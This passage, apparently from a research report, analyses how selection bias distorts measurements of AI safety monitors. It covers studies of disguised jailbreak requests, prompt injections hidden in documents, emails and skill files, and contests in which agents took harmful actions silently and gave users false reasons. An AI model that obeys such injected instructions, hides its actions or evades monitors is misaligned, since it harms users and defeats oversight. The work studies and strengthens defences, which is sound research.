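| 50% | 36% | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| 5% | 14% | −0.76 | −0.41 |
| 1% | 10% | −0.82 | −0.55 |

A stricter gate strengthens the effect because the attempts that pass have more similar sums of severity and obviousness. Most of these sums lie just below the limit, while the difference between severity and obviousness varies as much as before. If all the sums were identical, an attempt that was one point more severe would have to be one point less obvious, and the correlation would be −1. Elwert and Segarra note that ψ always rises as the gate becomes stricter.

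Selection can also reverse the correlation between severity and obviousness. If that correlation is +0.5 among all attempts, so that severe requests tend to be more obvious, it is negative among working attacks when fewer than about 44% of attempts pass. If the monitor's score closely tracks obviousness, severe attacks would then score higher than mild ones among all attempts but lower among those that work.

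These figures assume that obviousness and severity alone decide whether an attempt passes the gate. Luck weakens the effect. Suppose an attempt passes only if the sum of its obviousness, its severity and a random term with the same variance as either trait is below a threshold. If the two traits are uncorrelated across all attempts, their correlation among the attempts that pass is −0.27 when 50% pass and −0.40 when 5% pass. It never goes below −0.5, however strict the gate is.

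With some gates, however, greater strictness weakens the association between severity and flags. Suppose that being obvious and being severe each multiply the odds of success by 4/9, as in a logistic model with no interaction. If 60% of disguised mild attempts work, the odds ratio between severity and flags among working attacks is 0.86. If only 1.5% work, it is 0.995, or almost no association. When success is rare, its odds nearly equal its probability, so the two traits each multiply the probability by a nearly constant factor, much as they do at the two-filter gate. A low success rate alone therefore does not show that selection has produced a strong association.

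A gate could also apply a separate limit to each trait, refusing attempts that are too obvious or too severe. Independent traits would then stay independent among the attempts that pass. *Independence Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) proves this for normally distributed traits, but shows that with Student's *t*-distribution, which has heavier tails, two uncorrelated traits can become positively correlated after such a cut.

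### When the direction is predictable

An analyst rarely knows all four selection probabilities but may know enough about the gate to predict the direction of the bias. Jiang and Ding prove that selection cannot raise the odds ratio if both traits change the selection probability in the same direction and the interaction between them is not positive.

At the original gate, 60% of disguised mild attempts succeed. Making an attempt obvious lowers that rate by 20 percentage points, and so does making it severe. If the two effects were additive, 20% of obvious severe attempts would succeed. The actual rate is 4%, so the interaction is negative and the odds ratio has to fall.

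The mirror-image result is that when one trait makes success more likely and the other makes it less likely, selection cannot lower the odds ratio between them unless their interaction is negative. At the extra-effort gate, obviousness makes success less likely and severity makes it more likely. Adding the two effects gives a predicted success rate of 16% for obvious severe attempts, but the actual rate is 32%, so the interaction is positive and the odds ratio must rise.

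Successful severe attacks don't necessarily look less suspicious than successful mild ones, even when obviousness and severity both make refusal more likely. Suppose that 190 disguised mild attempts work, along with 70 disguised severe, 70 obvious mild and 30 obvious severe ones. Each trait sharply reduces success, yet the odds ratio between obviousness and severity among working attacks is 1.16. The monitor catches 30% of the severe ones and 27% of the mild ones.

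Nguyen and colleagues show that if two unrelated traits both raise or both lower the chance of success, they are negatively associated among the successes, among the failures or among both. Here the negative association is among the failures, where the odds ratio is 0.41.

The direction can also follow from how the gate works. *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties of Conditioning* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2007) uses *sufficient causes*, which are sets of conditions that together guarantee an effect. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) develops the theory and applies it to a study of psychiatric disorders in siblings. The analysis there assumes that neither of two causes ever prevents the effect in anyone, and that no sufficient cause requires both. If the two causes are otherwise unrelated, they then cannot be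 positively associated among cases where the effect occurs.

For attacks, the effect is success, and its causes are disguise and mildness. The first assumption means that disguising a request or making it milder never causes it to fail. That would be false if some disguises were so elaborate that the target model misunderstood the request. The second means that no attempt needs to be both disguised and mild to work. If both assumptions hold, then among attacks that work, severe ones are at least as likely as mild ones to be disguised.

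The two-filter gate breaks the second assumption, because some attempts would trigger both filters unless they were both disguised and mild. The gate creates no association because, as VanderWeele and Robins also show, independent causes that act through separate sufficient causes remain independent among cases where the effect does not occur. Here the effect is refusal, each filter is a separate route to it, and the working attacks are the cases that are not refused.

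A biased result can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Jiang and Ding discuss a study that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between antibiotic use in pregnancy and sudden infant death. If selection can only have lowered this figure, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. Similarly, if selection can only have lowered the odds ratio between severity and detection, a monitor that catches severe working attacks more often than mild ones also does so across all attempts. If it catches them less often, the cause could be either selection or the monitor.

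### Incident logs

An incident log might contain every attempt the monitor flagged, plus every attempt that did noticeable damage. Unlike a set of working attacks, it includes failed attempts, but only those the monitor flagged, so severe attacks may still appear to be the monitor's weak point.

Suppose the log covers the same 1,000 attempts, and a missed attack does noticeable damage only if it is severe and works. The log then holds all 500 obvious attempts, which the monitor flagged, and the 100 disguised severe attacks that worked, but no disguised mild attempts. The monitor caught 100% of the mild attacks in the log and 71% of the severe ones, although it caught 50% of each across all 1,000 attempts.

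The overall catch rate in the log is 83%, well above the true 50%. An analyst would think the monitor is better than it really is, and that it has particular trouble with severe attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues adapt an example with the same structure. Of 100 guests at a party, 50 ate tainted food. Ten guests had flu, five who ate the food and five who did not. Everyone who ate the food or had flu developed a fever, and no one else did. Among the feverish guests, 10% of those who ate the food had flu, compared with all five of those who did not. A feverish guest who avoided the food must have had flu, just as a logged attack that the monitor missed must have done damage.

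If the log includes everything the monitor flagged, both selection probabilities for flagged attempts are 1, and the selection factor simplifies to the logging rate for missed mild attempts divided by the rate for missed severe ones. If people noticed and logged 30 of the 250 missed mild attempts and 100 of the 250 missed severe ones, the factor would be 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3.

Severe attacks can be harder to notice than mild ones. A stolen database, for example, may stay hidden longer than a defaced web page. If the log contained 100 of the missed mild attempts and 30 of the missed severe ones, the factor would be 3.3. The monitor would then appear to catch 89% of severe attacks and 71% of mild ones.

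*Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a similar dispute in medicine. A professor had used autopsy data to argue that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. The author and a physician, Willem van der Linden, showed that different risks of death could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. Autopsies include only people who died, much as an incident log includes only attempts that someone had a reason to record.

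### Reviewers who put severe cases first

In a working system, flagged attempts often go to human reviewers, who may prioritize the severe ones. This sensible policy can make severe attacks look less suspicious in the data on attacks that got through.

The two-filter gate creates no association between severity and disguise on its own. It lets through 160 disguised mild, 80 disguised severe, 80 obvious mild and 40 obvious severe attempts. The monitor flags the obvious ones, and reviewers stop half of the flagged mild attempts and 90% of the flagged severe ones. That leaves 40 obvious mild and 4 obvious severe attempts, plus all the disguised ones, which get through without review.

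Of the attacks that got through, the monitor had flagged 20% of the mild ones and 5% of the severe ones. The odds ratio is (4 × 160) / (40 × 80) = 0.2. This link between severity and flags arose because the reviewers stopped more of the severe attempts, not because of the monitor or the target model.

The extra selection factor is the share of flagged severe attempts that survive review divided by the share of flagged mild attempts that do. Here it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Better review of severe cases makes the factor smaller, so the monitor can appear to get worse on severe attacks while the whole system gets safer. If the same reviewers worked behind the original gate, the odds ratio would be the product of the two factors, 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.

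If reviewers stopped the same share of flagged attempts at both severity levels, the factor would be 1. The catch rate among attacks that got through would still fall, but equally for severe and mild ones. The factor could be above 1 if the system blocked mild cases automatically but left severe ones waiting for a specialist, because more of the flagged severe attacks might then get through. To distinguish these possibilities, an analyst needs to know what happened to each case after the monitor flagged it.

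### Range restriction

Selection can change the correlation between two variables even when it depends on only one of them. *Range restriction* occurs when the data contain only part of the range of one variable. For example, a dataset of undetected attempts contains only scores below the monitor's threshold.

Suppose that severity and score follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of +0.5, and that the dataset includes only the attempts with the lowest scores. Severity plays no separate part in the selection. The same ψ gives the new correlation, because the variance of the scores falls to 1 − ψ of its original value:

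correlation among the selected = ρ√(1 − ψ) / √(1 − ψρ²).

If the dataset keeps only the lowest 50% of scores, the correlation falls from +0.5 to +0.33. It falls to +0.21 with the lowest 5% and +0.18 with the lowest 1%. With a limit on the sum of two traits instead, it would fall from +0.5 to +0.04, −0.41 and −0.55 respectively.

Average severity still rises by the same amount for each extra point of score, but the scores now vary less, so they account for less of the variation in severity. In this model, range restriction cannot reverse a correlation or create one where none existed.

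Jiang and Ding show that the odds ratio stays the same if selection depends on only one of the two variables. In the earlier case, the monitor catches 75% of severe attempts and 50% of mild ones, which gives an odds ratio of 3. If 22% of obvious attempts and 50% of disguised ones work, whatever their severity, the catch rates among working attacks fall to 57% for severe ones and 31% for mild ones, but the odds ratio is still 3.

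## What measured attacks show

Three studies recorded the monitor's verdict and the attack's effect for both failed and successful attacks. Luo and colleagues found a large negative selection gap, Biswas found almost none, and the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues produced a large positive gap.

### A score that put working attacks below failed ones

Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain and a disguised form. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled each reply as harmful or harmless. The monitor was another classifier, trained to separate harmful requests from safe ones using part of the target model's internal state. It scored each request before the model replied but did not block any.

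The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones, as it was trained to do, with an AUROC of 0.936 in the plain form and 0.803 in the disguised form. Disguise made the harmful requests look safer, but it also raised the number that worked from 5 to 27 out of 100.

Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 disguised requests that worked with the 73 that failed. The AUROC was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so a random working attack scored higher than a random failed one only 22% of the time. Disguise did not create this reversal, since the AUROC was even lower among the plain requests, at 0.128, although only five of those worked.

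To see what this would mean for a filter, Luo and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless requests, and it actually flagged 5.7%. The filter stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 working ones (14.8%), or 35 of the 100 overall. The covariance formula gives the selection gap:

(0.04 − 0.35 × 0.27) / 0.27 = −0.20.

The catch rate therefore drops by 20 percentage points, from 35% of all attempts to 15% of working attacks.

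The gap depends heavily on the threshold. When Luo and colleagues loosened it to a nominal 10% false positive rate, the filter caught 67% of all attempts and 30% of the successful ones, a gap of −37 points. At a nominal 1%, the threshold was above every score in the set, so the filter caught nothing and the gap was zero.

At the 5% setting, the filter still cut the number of working attacks from 27 to 23, about 2.6 times the reduction expected from blocking 5.7% of requests at random. But 35% of the attacks that passed the filter worked, compared with 27% before filtering. The target model was thus more likely to comply with harmful requests that received low scores.

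### Changing the target, the judge and the monitor

Luo and colleagues sent the same 100 disguised requests to two more small open models, Mistral and Qwen, and also built a version of the score from each model's internal state. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacks that worked from attacks that failed.

| Model whose internal state gave the score | Llama as target (27 worked) | Mistral as target (70 worked) | Qwen as target (10 worked) |
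|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Mistral | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Qwen | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The AUROC confidence intervals for Llama and Qwen as targets all lie below 0.5, while the three for Mistral include 0.5. Mistral answered 68 of the 100 harmful requests without any disguise. Disguise made 14 requests succeed that had failed before and 12 fail that had succeeded, so it had almost no net effect. If shared cues explain the pattern, AUROC should be roughly 0.5 for a model that seldom refuses. The three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

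The reversal also appeared with stronger attacks. Luo and colleagues tried seven attack methods on Llama and had two judges label the results, which gave 14 comparisons with AUROCs between 0.19 and 0.54. Six were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above it. But these comparisons and the nine in the table all use the same 200 requests, so they estimate that the 23 together carry about as much information as two or three independent ones.

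The number of successful attacks depended on the judge. Llama Guard labelled 27 of the 100 disguised requests to Llama as successes, while the second judge, a Qwen3 model, labelled only 14, all among those 27. The AUROC was 0.220 with either set of labels. The two judges' labels matched on only 66% of Mistral's replies. Luo and colleagues excluded a third judge from their conclusions because it labelled about 30% of outright refusals as successes. No human audited the labels.

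The size of the gap is also uncertain because there were at most 27 successful attacks. The filter's catch rate was 27.7 percentage points lower for working attacks than for failed ones, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 44.8 points. The direction of the gap is much better established, and it held when Luo and colleagues drew five new replies to each request, which gave AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they combined the replies.

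A different monitor had a positive selection gap on the same attacks. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal readings, this time using labels for which harmful requests had worked. On held-out requests, its AUROC for predicting success was 0.930. When it blocked as many requests as the original filter, only 6.2% of those that passed worked, or about 4 out of 65, compared with 23 before. It must therefore have caught about 23 of the 27 working attacks, or 85%, while catching 35% of all attempts. That is a selection gap of about +50 points, so the sign of the gap depends on the monitor as well as the attacks.

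For other attacks, 0.930 is probably optimistic. The same method reached 0.725 on 350 requests from another collection, WildJailbreak, and 0.883 on the original requests when the second judge supplied the labels. But the experiment shows that the target model's internal state contained information about success that the original score ignored or used the wrong way round.

Luo and colleagues also ran Llama Guard as a monitor on the requests instead of the replies. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, but its AUROC for distinguishing which of the 100 disguised requests succeeded was 0.507 (interval 0.500 to 0.521). An interval that narrow is hard to get from 27 successes unless most of the scores are tied. Llama Guard probably gave nearly all the requests the same score. If so, the result does not show that it ranked them at random.

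On the 350 WildJailbreak requests, Llama Guard tended to give successful attacks higher scores than failed ones (0.625), while the original score tended to be lower for successful attacks (0.359). But Llama Guard had also judged the replies, so a bias common to both sets of judgments could have raised its figure.

### Detectors with little or no gap

Biswas tested three prompt-injection detectors on 210 attacks, each a document containing a hidden instruction. One detector came from the company Protect AI, and the other two came from Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 family, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas asked two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, to summarise every document, regardless of whether the detectors had flagged it.

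In the table, the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The last three columns follow from the published counts and rates.

| Detector | Target | Caught attacks that worked | Missed attacks that worked | Catch rate, all attempts | Catch rate, working attacks | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 7B | 46% (34–58) | 38% (31–46) | 32% | 36% | +4 |
| Protect AI | 3B | 43% (31–55) | 43% (35–51) | 32% | 32% | 0 |
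| Prompt-Guard 86M | 7B | 37% (27–46) | 44% (36–54) | 44% | 40% | −4 |
| Prompt-Guard 86M | 3B | 45% (34–56) | 41% (32–50) | 44% | 47% | +3 |
| Prompt-Guard 22M | 7B | 27% (0–55) | 42% (35–48) | 5% | 3% | −2 |
| Prompt-Guard 22M | 3B | 18% (0–45) | 44% (37–51) | 5% | 2% | −3 |

The gaps are small and have no consistent sign. For the larger Prompt-Guard detector, the sign depends on the target model. In every row the intervals for caught and missed attacks overlap, and Biswas concludes that the detectors let working and failing attacks through at similar rates.

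Overlapping intervals are not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose two independent groups each have an interval of plus or minus 10 points. Their intervals overlap until the estimates are 20 points apart. But the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the interval for the difference is only about plus or minus 14 points. A difference of 17 points would be statistically significant even though the two intervals overlap.

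A non-significant difference would not prove that two rates are equal. In the first row of the table, caught attacks worked 8 points more often than missed ones. A standard calculation gives an interval of about −6 to +22 points for that difference, which corresponds to a selection gap of −3 to +12 points. A study with 67 caught attacks and 143 missed ones would need a true difference of about 20 points to detect it four times out of five.

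To show that two rates are equal for practical purposes, a researcher must first choose a margin, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside it. With success rates near 41% and a margin of 5 points, that would take about 740 attacks in each group, even if the observed difference were zero. The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, two or three of which worked, so its results are compatible with either no difference or a very large one.

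Biswas's data are evidence against a gap as large as the one Luo and colleagues found, at least for the two larger detectors. The data are consistent with either no gap or a gap of a few points. The six rows are also less independent than they look, because they all use the same 210 attacks.

A small overall gap could also hide larger gaps in particular categories of attack. The attacks fall into seven categories of 30. One category, instructions to replace words with emoji, worked every time on both target models, so it accounts for about a third of all successes. The Protect AI detector caught 27% of the emoji attacks, compared with 32% of all attacks, and the larger Prompt-Guard detector caught 47%, compared with 44%. Both detectors therefore caught the emoji attacks about as often as attacks overall, even though the emoji attacks always worked.

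### A contest in which detected attacks worked more often

LLMail-Inject, the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, is far larger than either of the other studies. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, each an email meant to make an assistant send a message without permission. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even when a defence detected the email, so the data include working attacks that the monitor caught.

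Abdelnabi and colleagues published diagrams of the outcomes for the first phase, which had about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved the attacker's email in about 362,000 of them, and these were split almost equally between undetected and detected. Counts below are rounded.

| Outcome | Of 180,000 undetected submissions | Of 183,000 detected submissions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant used its email tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
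| It also used the right address | 6,100 (3.4%) | 28,600 (15.6%) |
| It also sent the right content | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Detected submissions triggered the tool more than four times as often as undetected ones and achieved the full aim seven times as often. The defences caught 50% of all retrieved submissions and 83% of those that triggered the tool, a selection gap of +32 points. Among submissions that achieved the full aim, they caught 88%, a gap of +37 points.

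The released dataset shows a similar contrast. About 29,000 distinct prompts triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of those, roughly one in ten, also evaded the defences. The proportions may differ from those in the diagrams because the dataset figures count distinct prompts from both phases, while the diagrams count submissions from the first phase only. A participant could also submit the same prompt against several defences, some of which might catch it while others did not.

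After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each detector on the submissions that had triggered the tool. Of the 25,323 such submissions in the first phase, a language model used as a judge caught 99.4%, and two versions of a text classifier caught 60% and 68%. If the positive gap holds for each detector separately, its catch rate among all attempted attacks would be lower than its rate among these working attacks.

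Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the diagrams as evidence of a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. That is plausible, but the way the contest worked could explain some of the gap.

In the released annotations, about 7% of submissions contain no injection. Such emails would tend to be neither detected nor successful, but they cannot explain much of the difference. Even if all of them went undetected and failed, removing them would raise the success rate among undetected submissions only from 4.0% to about 4.7%.

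Repeated tries may matter more. A team whose email triggers the tool but gets caught has good reason to submit many variants, and can stop once one gets through. Each caught variant that still triggers the tool adds another detected, working attack to the data. Teams that eventually beat the language-model judge needed 506 submissions on average before their first success, compared with 89 for the text classifier. A few persistent teams could therefore have produced many of the detected, working attacks.

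Some parts of the contest used only spotlighting, a defence that marks emails as untrusted text and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them. Spotlighting doesn't detect attacks, but it stopped almost every attack on Phi-3, one of the two target models, when the assistant had many emails to read. If the diagrams count those submissions as undetected, they include many failed attacks that no detector examined, which would widen the gap.

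The same pattern appears in separate diagrams for each of the contest's four levels and for both target models, so it isn't simply a result of combining easy levels with hard ones. Those diagrams still combine different defences and teams, but the dataset records both for each submission, so an analyst could check how much of the gap remains when they are held fixed.

### When the model is its own monitor

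A fourth study, *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), examined whether AI agents recognise attacks themselves, not whether a separate monitor does. It analysed 1,342 episodes in which agents encountered harmful instructions inside skill files, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a task. An automated judge recorded whether the agent flagged the injected instructions and whether the attack succeeded.

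Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of the episodes that the agent flagged and 63% of those it did not. With an overall success rate of 50.5%, these figures imply that agents flagged about 20% of all episodes but almost none of the successful attacks. The selection gap is again about −20 points, but here it is nearly as large as the overall catch rate.

This is probably because an agent that recognises a malicious instruction usually declines to follow it, so recognition can stop the attack much as a blocking monitor would. The judge also assigned both labels in a single call, and Bhatti and Vaddina caution that the judge's instructions may account for part of the difference.

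Among models that flagged any injections, the one that flagged most often, in 68% of episodes, also had the highest attack success rate when it did not flag, at 82%. That rate covers only the 32% of episodes it did not flag, so it doesn't show that the model was the most dangerous overall. If almost none of its flagged episodes led to harm, its overall attack success rate was about 0.32 × 0.82, or 26%, which matches the lowest of the five models' overall rates, which ranged from 26% to 94%.

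Selection probably explains the high figure. The model with the 26% rate appears to be Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every version of the attack except one, and that version succeeded in 98.8% of 80 episodes. Removing the episodes in which the model recognised the attack would leave mostly episodes from that one version. A model vulnerable to more versions could have a lower attack success rate in its unflagged episodes and still be less safe overall.

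This pattern rests on very few models. Two of the five never flagged anything, including one with a 94% attack success rate, and a third flagged only 2 of 420 episodes. The model with the 26% rate also served as the judge, so it graded its own behaviour, perhaps leniently.

### Why the signs differ

The studies differ in what made an attack fail. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, an attack failed mainly when the target model recognised a harmful request and refused it, and the monitor had also learned to recognise harmful requests. Blocking cannot explain the gap, because the filter was never active and Luo and colleagues had fixed the requests beforehand.

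That leaves shared cues as the best explanation. Luo and colleagues suggest that disguising an attack may weaken the features the score relies on and separately change whether the model complies. Their experiment did not isolate the cause, so they treat this as a hypothesis.

Most of Biswas's attacks gave the target model little reason to refuse, such as telling it to translate its answer or write it backwards. Such an attack may have failed because the model ignored the instruction or couldn't carry it out. The detectors, by contrast, responded mainly to suspicious wording. When Biswas hid harmless-sounding instructions in ordinary documents, all three detectors gave them average scores of 0.07 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. If the features that trigger a detector have little to do with whether the target model obeys, the gap should be close to zero.

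In the email contest, an attack had to make the assistant treat part of an email as an instruction. A direct command may be more likely to work than a vague hint, and easier to detect. More direct wording would then increase both success and detection, producing a positive gap.

Another experiment by Biswas supports this explanation. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary-looking text and kept the version of each that the detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt-Guard detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. But the share of attacks that worked on the 3B target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%, because the rewriting often weakened the instruction.

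Suppose a researcher combined the 91 original attacks with the 91 rewritten versions, and that detection was unrelated to success within each set. The detector would catch about 21% of all 182 attacks and 29% of those that worked, a gap of +8 points. A detector with almost no gap on a fixed set of attacks can therefore have a positive gap once the data include attempts to evade it.

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, disguise lowered the monitor's scores and made attacks on Llama more successful, because it also got them past the model's refusals. Disguise helps an attack when the model would otherwise refuse, but it can hurt an attack that depends on a clear instruction. So a tester who knows only that attackers tried to avoid detection can't predict whether the monitor will look better or worse on the attacks that succeed.

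### Success is not severity

These studies compare a monitor's verdicts with whether attacks worked. None of them graded how much damage each working attack would do, so they don't directly test the prediction that selection makes severe attacks look less suspicious. The AUROC of 0.220, for example, compares attacks that worked with attacks that failed, and it would be the same if all 27 working attacks were equally severe.

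The sign of the selection gap also does not show whether the severity effect is present. A negative gap can occur without the effect, as at the two-filter gate, and a positive gap does not rule it out.

A direct test would need the monitor's score for every attempt, the result of running the attempt with the monitor off, and a severity rating from someone who had seen neither. The test would measure how often the monitor scores a severe attack higher than a mild one, first among all attempts and then among those that worked. A lower figure among working attacks would support the prediction. If the figure were equally low in both groups, the monitor would have a weakness on severe attacks that selection did not cause.

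Two of the datasets allow a rough version of this test. Biswas divides the 210 injections into 60 that insert scams or misinformation and 150 that only change how the model responds. The larger Prompt-Guard detector caught 78% of the first group and 31% of the second. Biswas has released the data, so an analyst could repeat the comparison using only the attacks that worked. The two groups don't rank attacks by severity, though, because the weakness that lets through an instruction to answer in emoji, which does little damage, could also let through a serious attack.

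The contest data are a closer match. At levels 3 and 4, the assistant used the ten most relevant emails to answer a user's question. At level 3, the attacker had to make it send a fixed word, while at level 4 the message had to contain a confidential profit forecast taken from another email. Leaking the forecast would be more damaging, so the level could serve as a crude measure of severity. But level 4 was also a more complex task, and the user asked a different question at each level, so the analyst would have to compare detection rates among all submissions before interpreting any difference among those that succeeded.

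## How red-team datasets choose the attacks they keep

Some red-team datasets (collections of attacks for testing AI systems) contain only successful attacks, though the organisers of the LLMail-Inject email contest kept failed ones too. Keeping only successes fits how many dataset makers see their work. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets, and 20 of them treated red teaming as a search for prompts that succeed. Nineteen worked only with single messages, which leaves out attacks that unfold over a conversation. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, so one team's choices about what to keep can shape tests that other teams run years later.

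### From 271,588 chats to 2,679 attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking email or fixing code, and the participant wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. The participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally run alongside their models, so the attacks only had to get past the models.

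| Stage | Attacks left | Who decided | What dropped out | What a monitor's catch rate would describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 271,588 | Participants, by choosing what to try | Exact duplicates | Everything these participants tried |
| Submissions | 67,634 | Participants, after seeing the agent's response | Attempts they did not ask to have judged | Attempts that someone thought worth judging |
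| Successes | 8,648 | Automated judges | Attacks that failed or left visible signs | Attacks that worked once and, in most scenarios, stayed hidden |
| Benchmark | 2,679 | The organisers | Successes beyond the ninth for each model and scenario | The same kind of attack, with more weight on models that are hard to beat |

The benchmark includes about 1% of the chats. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so even the full set of chats mostly reflects their habits.

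Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack. Most of the 203,954 chats they did not submit were therefore probably obvious failures, but some may have been successes they overlooked. The published success rates, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, count every unsubmitted chat as a failure.

The organisers then kept up to nine successes for each combination of model and scenario. This rule favours attacks on the models that were hardest to beat. Attack success rates imply roughly 1,670 successes from about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and roughly 60 from about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark contains 344 of the Gemini successes (about 21%) and 44 of the Opus successes (about 73%), so a success against Opus was more than three times as likely to be kept. If a monitor is worse at catching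 the attacks that beat Opus, its catch rate will be lower on the benchmark than on all 8,648 successes. The organisers can correct for this step by reweighting, because they know how many successes they sampled from.

The benchmark also holds less independent evidence than its size suggests. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, and only within the same model and scenario. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that told the agent it was inside a simulation. Those attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A monitor would probably catch nearly all of them if it recognised the template, and might miss nearly all of them otherwise.

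Most outside researchers see even less. Dziemian and colleagues publicly released 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on none of the closed models. They offer to run tests on the full benchmark. A good result on the public attacks would show little about the attacks that beat the most robust models, because those were not released.

### Attacks that leave no visible sign

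In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a language model also judged what the agent said and did in its final turn. An attack failed if the agent mentioned a suspicious instruction or hesitated over it. In some scenarios, an attack also failed unless the agent gave the user a false reason for the harmful action.

These requirements removed many attacks that had already done what the attacker wanted. Of the attacks that made the agent take the harmful action, 24% also passed the language-model judge for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks counted as successes are therefore only some of the attacks that worked, and a small share of them for Opus.

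The effect on a monitor depends on what it reads. One that checks the agent's final response for signs of an attack would do badly, because the judge has already discarded most attacks that left such signs. This is close to testing a monitor only on successful attacks that it missed, where its catch rate is zero by definition. A monitor that reads the agent's actions might do almost as well as before, since the harmful action still appears in the log.

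A monitor that reads incoming text might even catch these attacks more easily. Participants who needed the agent to stay quiet often told it to, and a language model tagged 119,485 attempts, or 44%, as containing commands to act silently or hide something. Ordinary emails and web pages seldom contain such commands. Requiring the agent to stay quiet could therefore make one monitor look worse and another look better.

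### Successes that fail on another model

Each attack in the benchmark worked on at least one model, but not necessarily on the model that a monitor protects. Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark against all 13 models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on the Qwen model, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. If a monitor protected Opus, its catch rate on these "successful" attacks would be measured almost entirely on attacks that fail.

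Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks from the Qwen model worked on Opus.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with a similar pattern. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers applied a stricter automated judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each model and scenario, which left 4,700. Attacks that succeeded against robust models again worked on many other models. Models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so a monitor that is itself a language model may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors if both come from one developer.

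### Tests built from another system's failures

Researchers who build tests of language ability faced a related problem several years ago. As models improved, ordinary tests became too easy, so some researchers used a model to remove the easy questions. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied the effects of this filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 models and four tests. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, deleted the questions that these classifiers usually got right, and gave the rest to all 18 models.

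Filtering with a strong model made the tests much harder. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. Filtering hurt the model used as the filter most. No model rose in the ranking on tests it had filtered itself, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places.

The ranking of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of that may be noise, because the filtered scores were so close that a few questions could change the order. But noise alone should have moved some models up under their own filter, and none rose.

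Writing questions to defeat a model can create the same bias. Phang and colleagues studied a test written to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at chance on it, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

This bias can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 attacks and keeps the 200 that monitor A misses. Monitor B, a newer version of A, catches 790 of the 800 attacks that A catches and 60 of the 200 that A misses, or 85% of the total. Monitor C works differently and catches 70% of each group. On the 200 kept attacks, A catches none, B catches 30% and C catches 70%, so C looks better than B even though B catches more attacks overall.

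Agent contests select attacks that fool the target model rather than a monitor. But the bias could carry over to a monitor built from the target model or a close relative. In the benchmark from Dziemian and colleagues, 587 attacks (22%) came from successes against Amazon's Nova models and 272 (10%) from successes against OpenAI's GPT models. A monitor built on Nova would face about twice as many attacks that had succeeded against its own model family as a monitor built on GPT would. Nobody has measured the size of this effect on the benchmark. It could be small, because a model that follows a hidden instruction while working as an agent may still recognise it when prompted to look for attacks.

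### Failures that are really labelling mistakes

A test built from a system's failures also includes bad questions, because the system can "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less often on the questions left by stronger filters. The researchers could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Newer tests have the same problem. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, expert reviewers blamed many of the near-universal failures on unclear wording or on questions with more than one defensible answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve models got wrong. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset, and in another, a typo garbles the correct choice. No clinician reviewed the questions, so the number of faulty ones is unknown.

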